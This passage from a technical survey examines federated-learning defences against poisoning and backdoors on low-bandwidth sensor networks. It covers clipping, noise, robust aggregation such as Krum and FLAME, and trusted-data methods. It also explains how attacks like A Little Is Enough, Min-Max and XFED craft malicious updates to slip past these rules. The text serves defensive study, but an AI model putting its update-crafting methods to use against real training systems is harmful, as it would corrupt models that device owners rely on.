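For example, if a model has a single parameter and last round's combined update was 5, honest clients might now send 4.8, 5.1 and 5.3. Ordinary clipping needs a limit of at least 5.3 to leave these updates unchanged, which also lets a malicious client send −5.3. Centred clipping limits the distance from last round's update, so a limit of 0.5 leaves the honest updates unchanged and keeps a malicious one between 4.5 and 5.5.

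Karimireddy and colleagues proved that if at most a tenth of the clients are malicious, the squared error of the result is at most 4,000δρ², plus a term that shrinks with each repetition. Here δ is the malicious share and ρ is the typical distance between two honest updates. The constant, which they did not try to reduce, is so large that the numerical bound has little practical use. With a tenth of the clients malicious, the result could be 20ρ from the honest average and still satisfy the bound. The proof also assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, which is rarely true of sensors in different places.

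Centred clipping alone does not stop the drift, because it ignores which client sent what in earlier rounds. The same paper proves that under any such rule, an attacker can keep the model away from the best solution however long training runs. The remaining error is proportional to the share of malicious clients and to the random variation in honest updates, which makes small, consistent manipulation hard to detect.

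Their remedy is momentum. Each client sends a running average of its recent updates instead of the latest one:

mₜ = (1 − β) gₜ + β mₜ₋₁

where gₜ is the new update and β is, say, 0.9. Random variation largely averages out over about ten rounds, but a steady malicious push does not, so the server can set a much tighter limit. On CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five of them malicious, centred clipping with momentum almost matched training without an attack, even against an attack designed to hide in the variation. Against another such attack, it did so with 11 malicious clients.

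In these experiments, every client reported in every round. A sensor that makes contact once every five days would need 50 days to collect ten updates, and it would have computed the oldest from a model the server replaced long ago.

### Adding noise

After clipping, the server can add a little random noise to every parameter. A backdoor planted through small updates depends on small, precise changes, which the noise may blur. Sun and colleagues found that noise made their overly loose limit of 5 work much better, with little loss of accuracy. The later experiments on Reddit comments and tweets showed smaller gains. Backdoor accuracy fell from about 62% to 57% and from about 60% to 55% on two of the Reddit tasks, and from 43% to 35% on the tweets.

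More noise gives more protection but damages the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already found that limits and noise strong enough to stop their backdoor also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. Wang and colleagues saw the same trade-off, and found that noise reduced accuracy more on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on common pictures. Honest clients with unusual data therefore lose more accuracy to this defence than others do.

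Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, used noise to obtain a mathematical certificate. Their server averages the updates as usual, then clips the parameters of the resulting global model, adds noise and sends it out. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model, which vote on each prediction. From the votes, the server calculates a radius for each input. If the malicious clients altered each of their poisoned training examples by less than this radius, the prediction is the same as it would have been without the alteration, except for a small chance of statistical error. For R identical attackers, the radius is

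radius = σ / (R L a) × √(m / 2P)

Here σ is the amount of noise in the attack round, m grows with the winner's lead in the vote, and L describes how strongly a change in the data affects training. P is at most 1 and falls as more clean rounds follow the attack. The term a is the product of the attacker's weight in the average, the factor by which it scales its update, its number of training steps, its learning rate and its share of poisoned examples. Scaling the update by 100 therefore divides the radius by 100.

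The certificate covers attackers who train on altered data and scale the result, all in a single round. It does not cover an attacker who writes arbitrary numbers into its update. The proof also requires a convex loss, meaning that the training error has no local minimum worse than the best one, so it does not apply to ordinary neural networks. Xie, Chen and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression, a much simpler model. When *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) used the method without these restrictions against a newer backdoor, the noise needed to stop the backdoor in most rounds reduced the model's accuracy by nearly half.

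Noise also makes the broadcasts harder to compress. The bridge sensors could receive the model over LoRa only because most parameters did not change from one broadcast to the next. If the server adds fresh noise to every parameter, they all change in every round. The server could instead send a short random seed from which clients generate the same noise themselves, but a client that missed a broadcast would then be missing that noise too. Voting with 1,000 copies is also a heavy burden for a battery-powered sensor that makes its own predictions.

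### Clients that train for days between contacts

A sensor that rarely connects can train between connections, but the longer it trains, the further its model tends to move from the starting point. Wang and colleagues observed a similar effect with the amount of data, as clients with more examples produced larger updates in the first round. Under a size limit that suits most clients, updates from the client that connects least often will therefore shrink the most.

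Suppose most clients report daily with updates of length 1, one sensor reports every ten days with an update of length 4, and the limit is 1. The server scales the sensor's update down to a quarter of its length. The sensor already reports a tenth as often as most clients, and clipping further reduces its influence on the model. Sun and colleagues and Wang and colleagues had all honest clients in a task make the same number of passes over their data, so their finding that clipping reduces accuracy only slightly may not hold for such a network.

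The sensor could avoid the cut by stopping early, or by keeping its model within the limit while it trains, as Wang and colleagues' attacker does. The second option makes better use of the limit, because the sensor looks for the best model within it instead of having the server shrink a model that lies far outside. Either way, the sensor loses much of what it could have learned in ten days.

Most adaptive limits do not solve this problem, because they adapt to each round rather than to each client. FLAME and SABRE-FL's version of clipping both base the limit on the cohort's median update length. As long as most clients are honest, attackers cannot push that median above the length of the longest honest update, but a sensor whose updates are always longer than most will have every one clipped. *FTA* (2023) sets aside the longest and shortest updates and uses the average length of the rest,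 because honest lengths fluctuate too much early in training for a fixed limit. This limit weakened older backdoors considerably, but the paper's own attack got past it with short updates.

A limit that grows with the time since a client's last contact would be fairer to the sensor. The server can track this time without trusting the client. If the limit rises by C for every round missed, an attacker can't increase the total drift by staying silent, because one update of length 10C adds up to the same drift as ten updates of length C. But the attacker can now cause all of that drift in one round. In a cohort of ten, the single update moves the average by C instead of 0.1C, and several attackers could stay silent and then send their updates in the same round. A ceiling on the limit reduces this risk, but it again cuts the updates of the clients that stay away longest.

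### Clipping updates that the server cannot see

Secure aggregation rules out any defence in which the server compares updates with one another, because the server receives only their sum. Clipping is easier to combine with secure aggregation because each client can check the length of its own update without seeing the others, and clip it before masking.

Karimireddy and colleagues point out that a single step of centred clipping also works with secure aggregation. The client needs to know the centre v, which it can work out only if it received the last two global models. Limits based on the cohort's median update length are harder to use, because the server would first have to collect the lengths, and malicious clients could lie about theirs.

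A malicious client will not clip its own update. The server could clip the combined update instead, but this is a much weaker defence. If it limits the average of ten updates to length 1, one attacker can send an update large enough to outweigh the other nine and move the model by 1 in any direction. If the server clipped each update to length 1 before averaging, that attacker could move the model by at most 0.1.

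The server therefore needs proof that a hidden update is short. Sun and colleagues suggested range proofs, which show that a hidden number lies within certain limits without revealing it. They mentioned an existing method, Bulletproofs, but considered an efficient version for secure aggregation an open problem. Such a proof can work as follows:

1. The client sends a commitment to its update, a kind of sealed envelope that hides the numbers but prevents the client from changing them later.
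2. It proves that the sum of the squares of the committed numbers is at most C².
3. The server combines all the commitments. With a suitable type, the result is a commitment to the sum of the updates, so the server can check that the clients masked the same updates that they had proved to be short.

Two later systems, RoFL and EIFFeL, build such checks into secure aggregation. RoFL uses commitments and range proofs. In EIFFeL, clients receive encrypted shares of one another's updates and help check them, so each client must also exchange data with the rest of its cohort.

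The number of extra bytes depends mainly on how the client commits to its update. A typical commitment takes 32 bytes, while a parameter takes four. With a separate commitment for each of the 28,450 parameters in Galal's model, the client would send 910 kB of commitments on top of a 114 kB update. At LoRaWAN's standard top rate and a 1% duty cycle, the commitments would take 37 hours to send and the update 4.6 hours. A single commitment to the whole update takes far fewer bytes, and the proof can be short because its size grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. If the commitment and proof together take 2 kB, they add about five minutes at the top rate and 1.8 hours at the slowest.

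The masks may use more bandwidth than such a proof. They replace the zeros in a compressed update with random numbers, so the bridge sensors' 5 kB updates would grow back towards their full 8,420 kB unless all clients agreed in advance which entries to send. Secure aggregation also requires the clients in a cohort to exchange several messages, and most of them must stay connected until the end. A valid proof shows only that an update is short, so PoisonedFL's clipped updates would pass, and the masks would prevent the server from seeing which clients kept pushing in the same direction.

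## Filtering and combining updates by agreement among clients

Clipping limits an update's length but not its direction, which is why PoisonedFL's fake clients could push the model in the same direction for thousands of rounds. A server that receives each update separately can also compare the updates with one another. Honest clients start from the same model and work on the same task, so their updates should be close together, and an update that does serious harm should be far from them. Defences built on this premise give little or no weight to updates far from the rest. Like clipping, they don't require clients to send or receive extra data.

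### Median, trimmed mean and geometric median

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two aggregation rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median sorts the clients' values for a parameter and takes the middle one. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean removes the largest and smallest values, a share β from each end, and averages the rest:

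trimmed mean = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β) n)

If most clients are honest, the median lies within the range of the honest values, whatever values the attacker sends. The same holds for the trimmed mean if the server removes at least as many values from each end as there are malicious clients. To choose β, the server therefore needs an upper limit on the number of malicious clients.

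The geometric median treats each update as a whole. It is the point z that minimises the sum of the distances to all the updates, Σᵢ ‖uᵢ − z‖. The ordinary average minimises the sum of the squared distances, so an update pulls the average harder the further away it is. With the geometric median, every update pulls equally hard. The server finds the point by repeatedly taking a weighted average that favours nearer updates. According to *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (2019), the geometric median tolerates any minority of malicious clients when the loss is convex.

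Yin and colleagues also worked out how accurate the first two rules are. Suppose n clients hold N examples each, all from the same distribution, and a share α of the clients is malicious. For strongly convex losses, a simple class that excludes ordinary neural networks, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than

α/√N + 1/√(nN)

The trimmed mean achieves this rate, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, and the median adds a term of 1/N. The rate's second term shrinks as more clients join, but the first, which comes from the attack, depends only on how much data each client has if the malicious fraction is fixed. With 100 clients, 100 examples each and a tenth of the clients malicious, both terms are 0.01. Recruiting more clients in the same proportions reduces only the second term.

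These rates also don't show how the error can depend on the size of the model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that under weaker assumptions about the honest updates, the error of both rules can grow with the square root of the number of parameters. Small errors in each parameter add up across the whole vector. For Galal's model of 28,450 parameters, the square root is about 169.

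### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues wanted a rule that compares whole updates. A simple candidate is to pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two attackers can defeat it. One sends an update so remote that it drags the average far away, and the other sends exactly that average, which always has the smallest total. Krum therefore ignores the most distant updates:

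1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances, where f is the largest number of malicious clients it expects. The sum is the update's score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and discards all the others.

Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores instead of only one. Krum requires n to be at least 2f + 3. With that many clients, every score includes the distance to at least one honest update, so a malicious update cannot get a low score just by being close to other malicious updates.

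Blanchard and colleagues proved that the update Krum selects points, on average, within 90 degrees of the true gradient (the direction that honest training would follow with unlimited data). The proof requires the true gradient to be long compared with the random variation in honest updates. With five clients, one of them malicious, the gradient must be more than 4.2 times as long as an honest update's typical distance from it. The gradient shrinks as training nears its end, so the guarantee eventually stops holding unless clients use more data for each update. Their server also treats a missing update as a vector of zeros, so an offline sensor counts towards the allowance f.

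### Five clients, one of them malicious

In this example, a model has two parameters and five equally weighted clients. Clients A to D are honest and E is malicious, so n = 5 and f = 1, the smallest cohort Krum allows with one malicious client. Each client's score is the sum of the two smallest squared distances between its update and the other clients' updates.

| Client | Update | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
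| A | (2, 0) | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| B | (3, 1) | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| C | (3, 2) | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| D | (0, 4) | 13 + 18 = 31 |
| E (malicious) | (−10, 12) | 164 + 269 = 433 |

The average of the four honest updates is (2, 1.75). The rules come this close to it:

| Rule | Result | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−0.4, 3.8) | 3.16 |
| Median | (2, 2) | 0.25 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | (1.67, 2.33) | 0.67 |
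| Geometric median | (2.28, 1.73) | 0.28 |
| Krum | (3, 1) | 1.25 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 4 | (2, 1.75) | 0 |

Only the plain average has a large error. Krum is the least accurate of the other methods because it uses a single client's update and discards three honest ones. Multi-Krum happens to be exact because it excludes only client E. Client D is honest, but its score is more than four times that of any other honest client, so Multi-Krum would exclude it next.

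### FLAME

FLAME, a defence against backdoors that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2022, combines filtering with clipping and noise:

1. The server measures the angle between every pair of the clients' trained models. A clustering algorithm then looks for a group that contains more than half of them, and the server discards every model outside it.
2. It computes how far each client's model has moved from the global model, and takes the median of these distances, S. It clips any remaining update longer than S to that length.
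3. It averages the clipped updates and adds them to the global model.
4. It adds random noise to every parameter, with a standard deviation proportional to S.

FLAME needs less noise than a defence that relies on noise alone, because its clustering has already removed updates that point in an unusual direction. The filter works only if models from honest clients form the majority group, but the server doesn't have to be given the exact number of malicious clients.

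### A formal definition of robustness

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure robustness with a single number. Let S be any set of n − f clients that might be the honest ones, and let x̄_S be the average of their updates. The robustness coefficient of a rule F is the largest possible value of

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² / ((1/|S|) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²)

where the sum runs over the clients in S. The top line is the squared error of the result. The bottom line is the spread of the honest updates, their average squared distance from their own average. The maximum covers every possible list of updates and every choice of S, because the server does not know who is honest. A rule is robust if this maximum is finite. In the five-client example, Krum's squared error is 1.56 and the honest spread is 3.69, a ratio of 0.42, but other updates would produce a higher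 one.

Practitioners had long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum because it did better in experiments, but nobody had bounded its error in this sense. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had come close, with a bound for a slightly modified Multi-Krum that compares the error with the largest distance between two honest updates instead of their average spread. Bareilles and colleagues proved that when Multi-Krum averages m updates, its coefficient is at most

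(n − f)/(n − 2f) × min( (√2 + 1)², (√(n − 2f)/√m + √(2f)/√m + f/m)² )

Their version counts one more neighbour in each score than Blanchard and colleagues' version, so the number of clients only has to exceed 2f. The next table gives the bounds for 100 clients, ten of them malicious.

| Rule | Coefficient at least | Coefficient at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any robust rule | 0.125 | |
| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |
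| Multi-Krum, m = 90 | 0.50 | 2.62 |

The bound falls as m grows, which fits practitioners' experience, but when attackers are few it starts to fall only once m exceeds about 17% of the clients. The bound is also loose when attackers are few. With no attackers and m = n, Multi-Krum is the plain average, which has no error, but the bound is still 1.

A coefficient of 2.62 means that the result may lie up to 1.6 times as far from the honest average as a typical honest update does. All these guarantees bound the error relative to the spread of the honest updates. They rule out the huge displacements that one client can cause with plain averaging, but allow an error about as large as the usual differences between honest clients.

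### Malicious updates that look typical

If client E in the example sends (3, 0.5) instead of (−10, 12), its update is close to those of A, B and C, and the honest client D becomes the outlier.

| Rule | Result | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (2.2, 1.5) | 0.32 |
| Trimmed mean | (2.67, 1.17) | 0.89 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 4 | (2.75, 0.88) | 1.15 |
| Median | (3, 1) | 1.25 |
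| Krum | (3, 1) | 1.25 |

All four defences now do worse than the plain average. Multi-Krum, which was exact before, keeps E and discards D.

A Little Is Enough (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that works against a server that takes the median of the clients' values for each parameter. The malicious clients estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values for each parameter, and all send μ − zσ. They choose z so that just enough honest values lie below μ − zσ to make it the median. With 50 clients, ten of them malicious, 16 of the 40 honest values must lie below it, which gives a z of about 0.25 if the honest values are normally distributed. Where the honest mean is smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation, the resulting median can have the opposite sign to the mean, so training moves backwards.

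The same update also passes Krum, because it differs from the mean by only 0.25σ in every parameter, while an honest update differs by about σ. Krum adds up 38 squared distances for each update and selects the update with the lowest total. If honest values vary independently with the same σ across d parameters, an honest update totals about 67dσ². A malicious update totals only about 31dσ², partly because it has nine identical copies at distance zero, so Krum selects a malicious update. The shift is small in each round but, unlike honest variation, always goes in the same direction.

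In 2020, Fang, Cao and colleagues designed attacks on particular aggregation rules. Against the median and trimmed mean, malicious clients send values just beyond the honest extremes, on the side opposite to the direction in which each parameter would otherwise move. Against Krum, they move an update as far backwards as they can while Krum still selects it. Min-Max, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr published in 2021, works without knowledge of the rule. The malicious clients all send the honest average plus a step in a harmful direction. They make the step as long as possible while keeping their update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.

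Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, tested A Little Is Enough and Min-Max on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, two of them malicious. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Rule | No attack | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.0 | 37.1 | 43.3 |
| Median | 62.1 | 31.9 | 32.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2 | 36.2 | 38.2 |
| Krum | 73.5 | 73.3 | 71.4 |

The median and trimmed mean did worse than no defence, as in the small example, and the median lost 20 points even without an attack. The attacks barely affected Krum, though it too lost points when there was no attack. By the calculation above, with two attackers among 20 clients, Krum rejects updates from the A Little Is Enough attack once z exceeds about 1.07, so these attackers' updates may have been too far from the mean for Krum to accept.

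### Attackers that do not coordinate

Many of these attacks require malicious clients to pool what they know and send matching updates. *XFED* shows that they can do without this. Each malicious client first trains honestly, which gives it a model φ. In the more damaging version of the attack, it then sends

φ − μ φ/‖φ‖

This shrinks every parameter towards zero by the same proportion. The client chooses μ based on how much the global model has changed from round to round. For each parameter, it adds four times the typical variation to the typical change, then sets μ to the length of the resulting vector. Malware could carry out this procedure on each infected device without contacting anyone.

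The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack cost on MNIST, with 20% of the clients malicious.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | A Little Is Enough | Fang | Min-Max | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.0 | 5.0 | 85.2 | 17.7 | 81.4 |
| Median | 94.6 | 8.0 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6 | 7.7 | 11.9 | 9.1 | 12.5 |
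| FLAME | 93.3 | 11.3 | not tested | 34.1 | 79.2 |

The three simpler rules prevented most of the damage from the strongest attacks, though they still lost 12 to 15 points to XFED. FLAME, the most elaborate defence in the table, failed almost completely, probably because its filter compares angles between models. Shrinking a model doesn't change its direction, so the filter can't distinguish a shrunken model from the honest one it came from. On the same dataset, FLAME already failed when 5% of the clients were malicious.

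CIFAR-10 was harder to defend. Under XFED, the trimmed mean lost 51.2 points on it, the median 26.1 and Multi-Krum 21.9. The paper recommends Multi-Krum for a server without its own trusted data, but only if fewer than 20% of the clients are malicious.

### Adding clients or data known to be honest

If a malicious update can look typical, the server needs other evidence of what an honest one looks like. Zhang, Yang and colleagues propose EnCAgg, a defence that gets this evidence from at least two clients that the server knows to be honest.

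1. The server projects all the updates onto the two directions in which they differ most, so that each becomes a point on a plane.
2. It groups points that lie close together, and sets the maximum gap according to the distance between two of the known honest clients.
3. It keeps the group nearest to those clients, along with isolated points that might be unusual honest updates.
4. A small neural network adds artificial points around the edge of the group to bridge the gap to such updates. The server groups everything again, discards what is still outside, and averages the real updates that remain.

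In the CIFAR-10 test above, EnCAgg reached 81.0% under A Little Is Enough and 80.6% under Min-Max, compared with 81.6% without an attack. It still exceeded 80% when 60% of the clients were malicious, a level at which any rule that relies on an honest majority fails. In a test on news recommendation, removing the artificial points lowered the results by only about 0.1 points, compared with 0.7 for removing the projection.

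This requires clients that are known to be honest, and an owner can hardly vouch for a sensor that stands unattended in a field. The training schedule would not suit such a sensor either, because every client uploaded after each small batch of data, 5,000 times in all on CIFAR-10. Even with a model as small as Galal's, that many uploads would take about 2.6 years at LoRaWAN's standard top rate and a 1% duty cycle.

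Other defences use trusted data on the server. FLTrust trains on a small trusted dataset and weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches that of the server's own update. An update that points more than 90 degrees away gets no weight. FLTrust was the most consistent defence in the XFED experiments, with a loss of 7.4 points on MNIST, but it depends on which classes the trusted data covers. When the researchers made that data more lopsided on the Purchase dataset, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9%.

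Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, correct the direction of an update instead of only reducing its weight. If r is the server's own update and g is a client's, the server replaces g with

(1 − λ) × (‖r‖/‖g‖) × g + λr, where λ = c (1 − cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between g and r, and c is 0.5 in the experiments. The server scales the client's update g to the length of its own update r, then pulls it towards r. An update at right angles to r keeps half its weight, and one that points the opposite way is replaced by r. On CIFAR-10, when 30% of the clients were malicious and reversed their updates, this method was 13.4 percentage points more accurate than FLTrust in one setting and 9.8 points more accurate in another. Two defences based on the geometric median failed to train a useful model under the Min-Max attack.

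The method's accuracy fell when the researchers removed three classes from the server's 3,000 trusted examples, but it remained higher than FLTrust's with all classes present. For a sensor that has data on a fault unknown to the server, a half-weighted update is much better than none. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), the server instead tests each client's model on trusted data, splits the clients into a low-error and a high-error group, and drops the high-error group. That group could easily include a sensor with data on an unfamiliar fault. The method also assumes that every client takes part in every round.

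### Honest updates that look malicious

Suppose seven sensors each hold the only examples of a different fault class, much like the clients in the bridge simulation. In this simplified example, the model has one parameter per class, and each sensor sends 1 for its own class and 0 for the other six. All seven sensors are honest, but the server is configured to tolerate one malicious client.

| Rule | Result | Classes that make progress |
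|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1/7 for every class | 7 |
| Median | 0 for every class | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 0 for every class | 0 |
| Krum | 1 for one class | 1 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 6 | 1/6 for six classes | 6 |
| Geometric median | 1/7 for every class | 7 |

For each parameter, six of the seven sensors send 0 and one sends 1, so the median and the trimmed mean discard the only update with information about that parameter's class, and the model never changes. Under Krum, all seven updates tie, and Blanchard and colleagues' version breaks the tie by choosing the sensor with the smallest identifier. Once the model has learned that sensor's class, the sensor's update shrinks towards zero. It is then closer to the other six updates than they are to one another, so Krum selects it again and training stalls.

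Multi-Krum loses one class each time, perhaps always the same one. The geometric median does well only because the example is symmetrical. If six sensors sent identical updates and the seventh had recorded a rare fault, the geometric median would equal the update sent by the six, and the seventh sensor's update would have no effect.

No cleverer rule can solve this problem completely. Consider a parameter that matters only for a rare fault, for which six sensors send 0 and the seventh sends 1. The seventh may be malicious and have invented the fault, in which case the honest average is 0. Or the seventh may be honest and one of the other six may be malicious, sending 0 to hide the fault, in which case the honest average is 1/6. The server receives the same seven numbers either way. A robust rule has to return 0, because in the first case all the honest sensors agree exactly. In the second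 case, its squared error is then 1/36, which is one fifth of the variance of the honest values (5/36).

The same argument for n clients, f of them malicious, gives the lower bound that Bareilles and colleagues state for every robust rule:

robustness coefficient ≥ f / (n − 2f)

More rounds of training do not remove this error, because the two cases keep producing the same messages. Suppose each client's loss is half the squared distance between the model and that client's own value. The best model is then 0 in the first case and 1/6 in the second. Any algorithm must end with the same model in both, so it misses the best one by at least 1/12 in one of them. In general, if G² is the spread of the honest clients' gradients, no algorithm can guarantee a final squared gradient below

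(1/4) × f/(n − 2f) × G²

If all honest clients had the same data and used all of it for each update, G would be zero and the bound would vanish. The bound grows with the differences between clients and with the share of clients that are malicious. Trusted data can get around the bound because it gives the server information beyond the clients' messages, but only for classes that the trusted data contains.

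### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Robust rules can still do far worse than the lower bound, as the median did with the seven sensors. Two methods are meant to close that gap. They average some of the updates before applying the robust rule, so that honest updates differ less from one another. Both run entirely on the server and add no radio traffic.

Bucketing comes from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, who also proposed centred clipping. In each round, the server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of s, averages each group, and applies a rule such as the median or Krum to the averages. Averaging in pairs roughly halves the spread of the honest updates.

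When updates are averaged in groups, one malicious client can corrupt its whole group's average. If ten of 100 clients are malicious, groups of two produce 50 averages, and the attacker may control ten of them, or 20%. With groups of four the attacker may control 40%, and with groups of five 50%, at which point no robust rule works. Small cohorts reach a limit at even smaller group sizes. Seven sensors in groups of two produce only four averages, too few for Krum.

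Bucketing does not fix the median in the seven-sensor example either. Each class appears in only one of the four averages, so the median is still 0 everywhere. Bucketing helps when several clients hold each kind of data, because the groups are then more alike.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues proposed in 2023, groups updates by closeness rather than at random. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to these averages. Since each average leaves out only f updates, the averages for honest clients contain mostly the same updates.

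With the seven sensors, each mixed update is the average of six. If the seventh sensor's update lies slightly further from the others than they lie from one another, the averages for the other six sensors all leave it out and contain 1/6 for each of the first six classes. The median then makes progress on those six classes, where it made none without mixing, but it is still 0 for the seventh. The excluded sensor is the most unusual one, and it may have the most valuable data.

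If a rule has a robustness coefficient of κ, mixing brings it down to at most

8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1)

This bound goes to zero as the share of malicious clients does, like the lower bound, whereas Krum's own bound does not. With one malicious client among 100, mixing lowers the best known bound for Krum from 5.9 to 0.56. With ten among 100, it raises the bound slightly, from 6.6 to 6.7, and with one malicious sensor among seven, it raises it from 7.0 to 10.7. Mixing may still help where the bound rises, as it did for the median above, but the formula no longer guarantees an improvement.

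The server has to compute the distance between every pair of updates, as it does for Krum. There are 21 distances for seven sensors and about half a million for a thousand clients, which a server can handle. The server also has to choose f in advance. If f is too low, malicious updates enter more of the averages, and if it is too high, the server leaves out more honest sensors with rare data.

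## Relying on an honest majority and on clients' past records

Krum, the trimmed mean and nearest-neighbour mixing all need an upper limit on the number of malicious clients in a cohort. A fleet's owner can at best estimate how many devices in the whole fleet an attacker controls. Even if most of the fleet is honest, a small cohort drawn at random will sometimes have a malicious majority, and one round with such a cohort can ruin the model.

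### From the fleet to the cohort

Suppose an attacker controls 10% of a large fleet, and the server combines updates from eight clients that it picks at random. The chance that exactly k of the eight are malicious is

(8 choose k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁸⁻ᵏ

where "8 choose k" is the number of ways to pick k clients out of eight. For k = 4 the chance is 0.46%, and five to eight malicious clients bring the total to 0.50%. At least half of the cohort is therefore malicious in about one round in 200, and the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without this happening is only about 0.6%. Krum reaches its limit sooner, because its minimum of 2f + 3 clients allows for only two malicious ones among eight. Three or more turn up in 3.8% of rounds.

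Larger cohorts help enormously, though less so if the attacker controls more of the fleet:

| Malicious share of fleet | Cohort | Rounds with half or more malicious | Chance of at least one in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 0.50% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 20 | 0.0007% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 40 | almost none | almost none |
| 20% | 8 | 5.6% | almost 100% |
| 20% | 20 | 0.26% | 93% |
| 20% | 40 | 0.002% | 2.1% |

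On slow links, a larger cohort mostly means a longer wait. If each of 240 sensors reports once a month, the server receives about eight updates a day. Cohorts of eight allow one round a day, so 1,000 rounds take 2.7 years. With cohorts of 20, they take nearly seven years. Collisions also become more common when more sensors transmit at once. If the sensors share three channels, use the same spreading factor and each transmit 1% of the time at random moments, about 95% of frames avoid a collision with eight sensors, but only about half do with 100.

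The calculation also assumes that every client is equally likely to take part, but an attacker can break this assumption by keeping its devices online permanently. If honest sensors are reachable a tenth of the time, the malicious 10% of the fleet then makes up 53% of the reachable clients. The server could pick clients from the full list in advance and wait for all of them, but each round would then last until the last one connected.

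### How large a cohort has to be

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how many clients the server must sample when it replaces the average in FedAvg with a robust rule. They point out that an earlier analysis had simply assumed that less than a third of every cohort is malicious. Let B of the N clients in the fleet be malicious, let n be the size of the cohort, and let f be the number of malicious clients that the rule tolerates. With probability at least p, no cohort in T rounds contains more than f malicious clients if

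n ≥ ln(T / (1 − p)) / D(f/n, B/N)

where D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). D measures how far the share that the rule tolerates lies above the share in the fleet. It has to be positive, and f/n has to stay below one half. Because f and n depend on each other, the paper also gives a cohort size for which a suitable f always exists:

n = ⌈ln(4T / (1 − p)) / D(1/2, B/N)⌉ + 2

If 10% of clients are malicious, sampling 26 per round is enough to be 99% certain that honest clients are the majority in all 500 rounds. Tripling the number of rounds raises this only to 29, but a malicious share of 20% raises it to 57 and a share of 30% to 143. These estimates are conservative, since a direct calculation for a large fleet with 10% malicious clients shows that 17 are enough for the same certainty. When Allouah and colleagues trained on FEMNIST with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, training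 failed if the server sampled fewer than 30 per round.

Using the smallest safe cohort weakens robustness. With 26 clients from a fleet of 150, 15 of them malicious, the best setting for f, the number of malicious clients the rule tolerates, was 11. That is 42% of the cohort, although only 10% of the fleet is malicious. The lower bound on any rule's robustness coefficient, f/(n − 2f), is then 2.75, compared with 0.125 if all 150 clients took part. Robustness is weaker in every round, even though bad cohorts are rare, because the server has to allow for honest updates being malicious. A second formula in the paper gives the cohort size beyond which the error hardly improves. For the same settings it is 369, so all 150 clients would have to take part.

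One of the paper's results does favour slow links. The error that remains after long training is proportional to

(f/n) × (σ²/K + ζ²)

where σ² is the random variation in a client's gradients, ζ² measures how much honest clients' data differ, and K is the number of training steps that a client takes before it reports. More steps reduce the random part and need no extra airtime, provided that clients make each step correspondingly smaller. They don't reduce ζ², which would be the larger part for sensors that each record a different fault.

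### Surviving a round with a malicious majority

Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, accept that malicious majorities will occur and limit what such a majority can do. Their method relies on the fact that an honest client's gradient cannot change much if the model has changed little.

1. In most rounds, the server samples a small cohort. Each client computes its gradient on the same examples twice, at the current model and at the previous one, and sends the difference.
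2. The server clips each difference to a limit proportional to the distance that the model moved in the last step. It combines the clipped differences with a robust rule and adds the result to its running estimate of the gradient.
3. Occasionally, with a small probability p, a larger cohort sends full gradients instead, and the server combines these into a fresh estimate.

An entirely malicious cohort can shift the estimate only about as much as honest clients might. The possible damage shrinks as training converges and the model's steps become shorter.

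To test this, Malinovsky and colleagues devised the shift-back attack, in which malicious clients behave honestly until they are a majority of the clients sampled in a round, then send the update that returns the model to its starting point. In their test, five of the 20 clients were malicious and each round sampled four, so malicious clients had a majority in about 3.2% of rounds. That was enough to keep a simple classifier at its starting point when the server did not clip, but with clipping the classifier converged to the exact solution. Every client had the whole dataset, so the test did not include differences in data between honest clients.

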